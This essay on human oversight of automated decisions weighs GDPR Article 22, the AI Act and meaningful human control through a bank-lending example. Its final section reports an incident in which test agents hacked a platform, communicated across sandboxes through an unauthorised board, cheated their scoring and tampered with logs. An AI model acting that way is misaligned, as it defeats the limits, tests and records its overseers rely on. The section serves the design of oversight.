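Suppose 100 people apply online for a bank loan over a weekend, and the bank's model would normally refuse 40 of them. On Friday night a data feed fails, so the model reads everyone's income as zero and refuses every application. The bank's software stops all decisions after 50 refusals, and the other 50 applications wait until Monday. About 30 of the 50 people refused should have got a loan. Without the stop, the model would have wrongly refused about 60.

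The stop prevented half of the wrongful refusals, even though nobody was meaningfully involved in these decisions. If only human judgement counted as oversight, the bank would get credit for employing Julia but not for the stop.

Baum and Laux would count some automatic limits as human involvement. In the form they call "anticipatory", a person sets the boundaries for a particular context before the system operates, and can revise them after seeing how it behaves. The stop could qualify if the head of lending chose the figure of 50 and reviews it every quarter. If the software company fixed the figure years ago and nobody can change it, the stop is ordinary design, which may still reduce risk but gives no one at the bank a way to correct the model.

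If the bank relies on the stop alone, the 30 people wrongly refused before it triggered can't discuss their case with anyone. Neither can someone the model wrongly refuses on a normal day, because a limit on totals doesn't respond to one applicant's missed payment.

The bank can make its decisions contestable again by offering human review on request, which Article 22 requires anyway if the bank relies on a contract or consent. An officer may do more good reviewing contested refusals than reviewing every file. If a third of the contested refusals are wrong, she needs to pick out errors only one and a half times as often as chance to do more good than harm. Applicants can also provide information that the model lacked. But this doesn't help people who don't complain, who may need help the most.

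Responsibility is easier to preserve. The head of lending can answer for the stop if she understood what it would let through. If human intervention is mainly a matter of accountability, as Lazcoz and de Hert think, a bank can remain responsible without having an officer review every file, but it needs people who govern the system and can show that they do.

Dignity may be lost permanently. An applicant who objects to being judged by a machine isn't helped if the machine stops after 50 refusals. An officer who confirms his refusal in ten seconds helps him little more, but one who reads his file and thinks about it gives him something, even if she decides wrongly. A duty to reduce risk protects his interest in having a person consider his case only by accident, because the bank could meet that duty with better software.

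### Arguments for and against transfer

Liu and Xu want governments to promote meaningful human control worldwide as a general standard for AI. They would let AI make routine decisions alone, require human supervision for moderate risks, and give a human the final decision in high-risk uses such as surgical robots. Under their scheme, however, Julia might have the final decision on loans. They acknowledge that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and that its unclear scope makes it hard to use directly in legislation.

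Some writers on medicine also support applying meaningful human control to AI oversight. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* calls the AI Act necessary but not sufficient, because the Act is about whether a system is safe to operate. It considers meaningful human control the better concept because it would leave decisions, responsibilities and values to humans. This is a good argument for a second standard in hospitals, but it doesn't show that this standard can measure compliance with the Act. A doctor could be fully in control of her decisions and still make more mistakes than the system.

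*When Doctors and AI Interact* finds a similar approach already in Article 22 of the GDPR and argues that the law should prohibit "black box" systems that allow neither meaningful control nor an explanation. But Article 22 has three exceptions that permit full automation, so it isn't a general requirement of human control. A ban on opaque systems could also increase harm if the transparent alternative makes more errors.

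Two further arguments rely on what the regimes have in common. Kowalczewska finds a shared ethical basis in the AI Act and the weapons talks, including the idea that humans can't delegate their responsibility to machines. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer advises organisations to take cues from the GDPR, which already requires a meaningful level of human involvement. This is sensible advice, since a bank that already has trained reviewers and written procedures for Article 22 shouldn't start from nothing. But these are preconditions for effective oversight, and the bank would still have to measure whether the reviewers help.

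On the other side, the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* argues that the phrase has yet to produce a clear and enforceable standard even for weapons. If it hasn't worked there, regulators have little reason to expect more from it elsewhere. A supporter could reply that diplomats left the phrase vague partly because they needed everyone's consent, whereas the EU has courts, regulators and standards bodies that can add detail. That is fair, but most of the useful content would then come from those institutions rather than from the phrase.

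A better objection is that meaningful control and effective oversight have different functions. A test for whether a person takes part can't also measure whether her part does any good, and the two officers show how much the answers can differ. Baum and Laux insist on this difference, yet they still see the literature on meaningful human control as a natural complement to their account, because their own categories describe a person's causal position and don't settle who is responsible.

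Hille, Hummel and Braun take a position in between. In *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (2023), they review how writers on healthcare use the concept and find no robust version of it. The doctors, designers, nurses, patients and relatives involved in a hospital may want different things from the same system. In a shorter piece, *Outgrowing the infancy?* (2023), they warn of "MHC-washing", in which a company labels a product as having meaningful human control without changing anything. They would keep the concept but broaden it to include enabling, exercising and evaluating control.

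This division is useful for the bank. The bank enables control when it gives its officers authority and time, and the officers exercise control when they read files and decide. Marta and Julia are alike in both respects, and only an evaluation shows how they differ. An analysis in Just Security similarly broadens control of weapons, treating it as a series of human judgements throughout a system's lifecycle rather than one person's act at one moment.

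Schwemer and Koivisto propose a more modest transfer on Verfassungsblog. They suggest exploring whether the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms) could share definitions of human oversight, intervention and review, which other laws could then apply to particular uses. They add that researchers must test the quality, timing and expertise of human input instead of assuming it works. Common definitions would at least stop a bank from presenting proof that a person intervened as if it proved oversight.

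The partial view has the best support. A bank can use the elements of meaningful control to decide who is fit to oversee its model, but it has to judge the oversight itself by what happens to the applicants.

### Institutions instead of one reviewer

Most of these tests still focus on the person who reviews the decision. Johann Laux's "institutionalised distrust" spreads that task over several people and public checks, so the bank wouldn't need to know in advance whether it had hired a Marta or a Julia.

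In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticise policymakers who respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by inserting a human. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". It is a trap because a human and an algorithm together form a new system with its own ways of failing. They want policymakers to choose the human's role first and then regulate the whole system, including the person. An earlier abstract, reposted by The Living Library under the same title, cites existing law on railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices as a source of ideas.

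*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes at least three layers of oversight. In real time, someone corrects individual outputs. At the systemic level, people study many outputs and may redesign the system, the task or the staff's working conditions. At the compliance level, officers enforce legal and contractual duties. Baum and Laux recommend these layers particularly where the person who makes the decisions must also oversee them, because she is badly placed to criticise a process she is part of.

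Suppose a second person at the bank rereads each of the 80 overrides without knowing who proposed it, and an override takes effect only if he agrees. Suppose he accepts 80% of the correct overrides and 30% of the wrong ones.

The second reader upholds 16 of Julia's 20 corrections and 18 of her 60 overrides that would have spoiled a sound result, leaving 102 errors instead of 140. For Marta, the second reader upholds 48 corrections and 6 mistakes, leaving 58 errors instead of 60. The second reader therefore removes nearly all of the harm Julia does without worsening Marta's results, and this takes 80 extra readings per 1,000 applications.

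But this arrangement may make the bank's position worse under the GDPR. Neither Marta nor Julia can now change a result alone, like the officer who had to refer cases to her manager. The bank would have reduced errors but weakened its claim that its decisions aren't solely automated. A regulator that treated the data protection test as the test of effectiveness would discourage the bank from using a second reader.

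Institutional oversight has weaknesses too. With three layers, each person can assume that someone else will catch the mistake. The bank also pays for all the layers and may judge them too favourably. Outsiders need information to challenge the bank's assessment, and Levitina proposes telling the people affected how far a human took part in the decision and how the human and the system interacted. An applicant could then base his complaint on how many people, if any, had read his file.

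### Agents too fast for case-by-case review

Reviewers in all of these arrangements receive an output and have time to consider it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the usual oversight models were designed for classifiers, which sort cases and pass the result to a human. AI agents may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees a result, and some of those steps have immediate effects.

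An incident in July 2026 illustrates the scale. AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, or closed test environments, used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

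A person who spent 30 seconds on each message or file would need about 580 hours, or 73 eight-hour days, to get through what the agents shared with each other in a week. That review would not cover everything the agents did.

The data protection test is of little use at this scale. Most of the agents' steps aren't decisions about a person, and no reviewer could have real influence over 10,000 messages a day. A regulator who applied the test would nearly always conclude, correctly, that nobody was meaningfully involved, but that wouldn't distinguish a well-supervised group of agents from a badly supervised one.

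The limits in the weapons drafts fit better, because states wrote them for machines that act without approval for each step. Suppose the bank uses agents to contact 5,000 borrowers who are behind on their payments. It could restrict them in much the same way as a commander restricts a drone:

- They may offer repayment plans of up to six months, but may not threaten legal action or close an account.
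- They may use the bank's messaging system and the borrower's file, and nothing else.
- They may run for eight hours and agree on 200 plans in total, and then have to wait until a person has checked a sample.
- They may not change these limits themselves.

Fixed caps also work without a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that someone who monitors a system live and steps in when necessary needs such a signal. A cap of 200 plans stops good and bad work alike, which slows the bank down but also limits the damage from a problem nobody has thought of.

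The Hugging Face incident shows how such limits can fail. The separate sandboxes were a limit on scope, but the agents found a way to communicate. Unlike a drone confined to a valley, an agent that is good at hacking may get around the software that confines it. The bank therefore has to enforce its limits with something its agents can't reach. According to Greenblatt, the agents in the incident also tried to tamper with logs, so whoever decides whether the bank's agents may continue needs records that those agents can't edit.

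Limits also have to apply to the whole group of agents. If each of 1,200 agents may send 50 messages, together they may send 60,000. The weapons drafts have the same gap if a state counts strikes per drone, because it could then launch a thousand drones.

A time limit is also difficult to set. Greenblatt reports that the agents developed a universal cheat for their test within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept cheats. If OpenAI had paused all of them after 24 hours until someone had looked at their work, the pause would have come too late to prevent the cheat but early enough to interrupt most of what followed. A two-hour limit might have prevented both, but it would also have interrupted a lot of harmless work.

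After the incident, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days to try to understand what had happened. A company can do this after a serious incident but not for every day's work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests combining several kinds of oversight according to what is at stake. At the bank, the board could approve the use of agents and review their overall results, the head of lending could monitor them and step in when something looks wrong, and an officer could approve each plan above a certain amount or for a vulnerable borrower.

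The bank's agents could stay within every limit and still do harm, for instance by talking borrowers into repayment plans they can't afford. The bank would notice this only if it counted how many plans fail, and for which groups of borrowers. Article 22 of the GDPR also still applies if an agent's decision seriously affects a borrower. A limit of 200 plans a night doesn't give her anyone to talk to about her plan, so the bank would need an officer who can read her file and change the plan.
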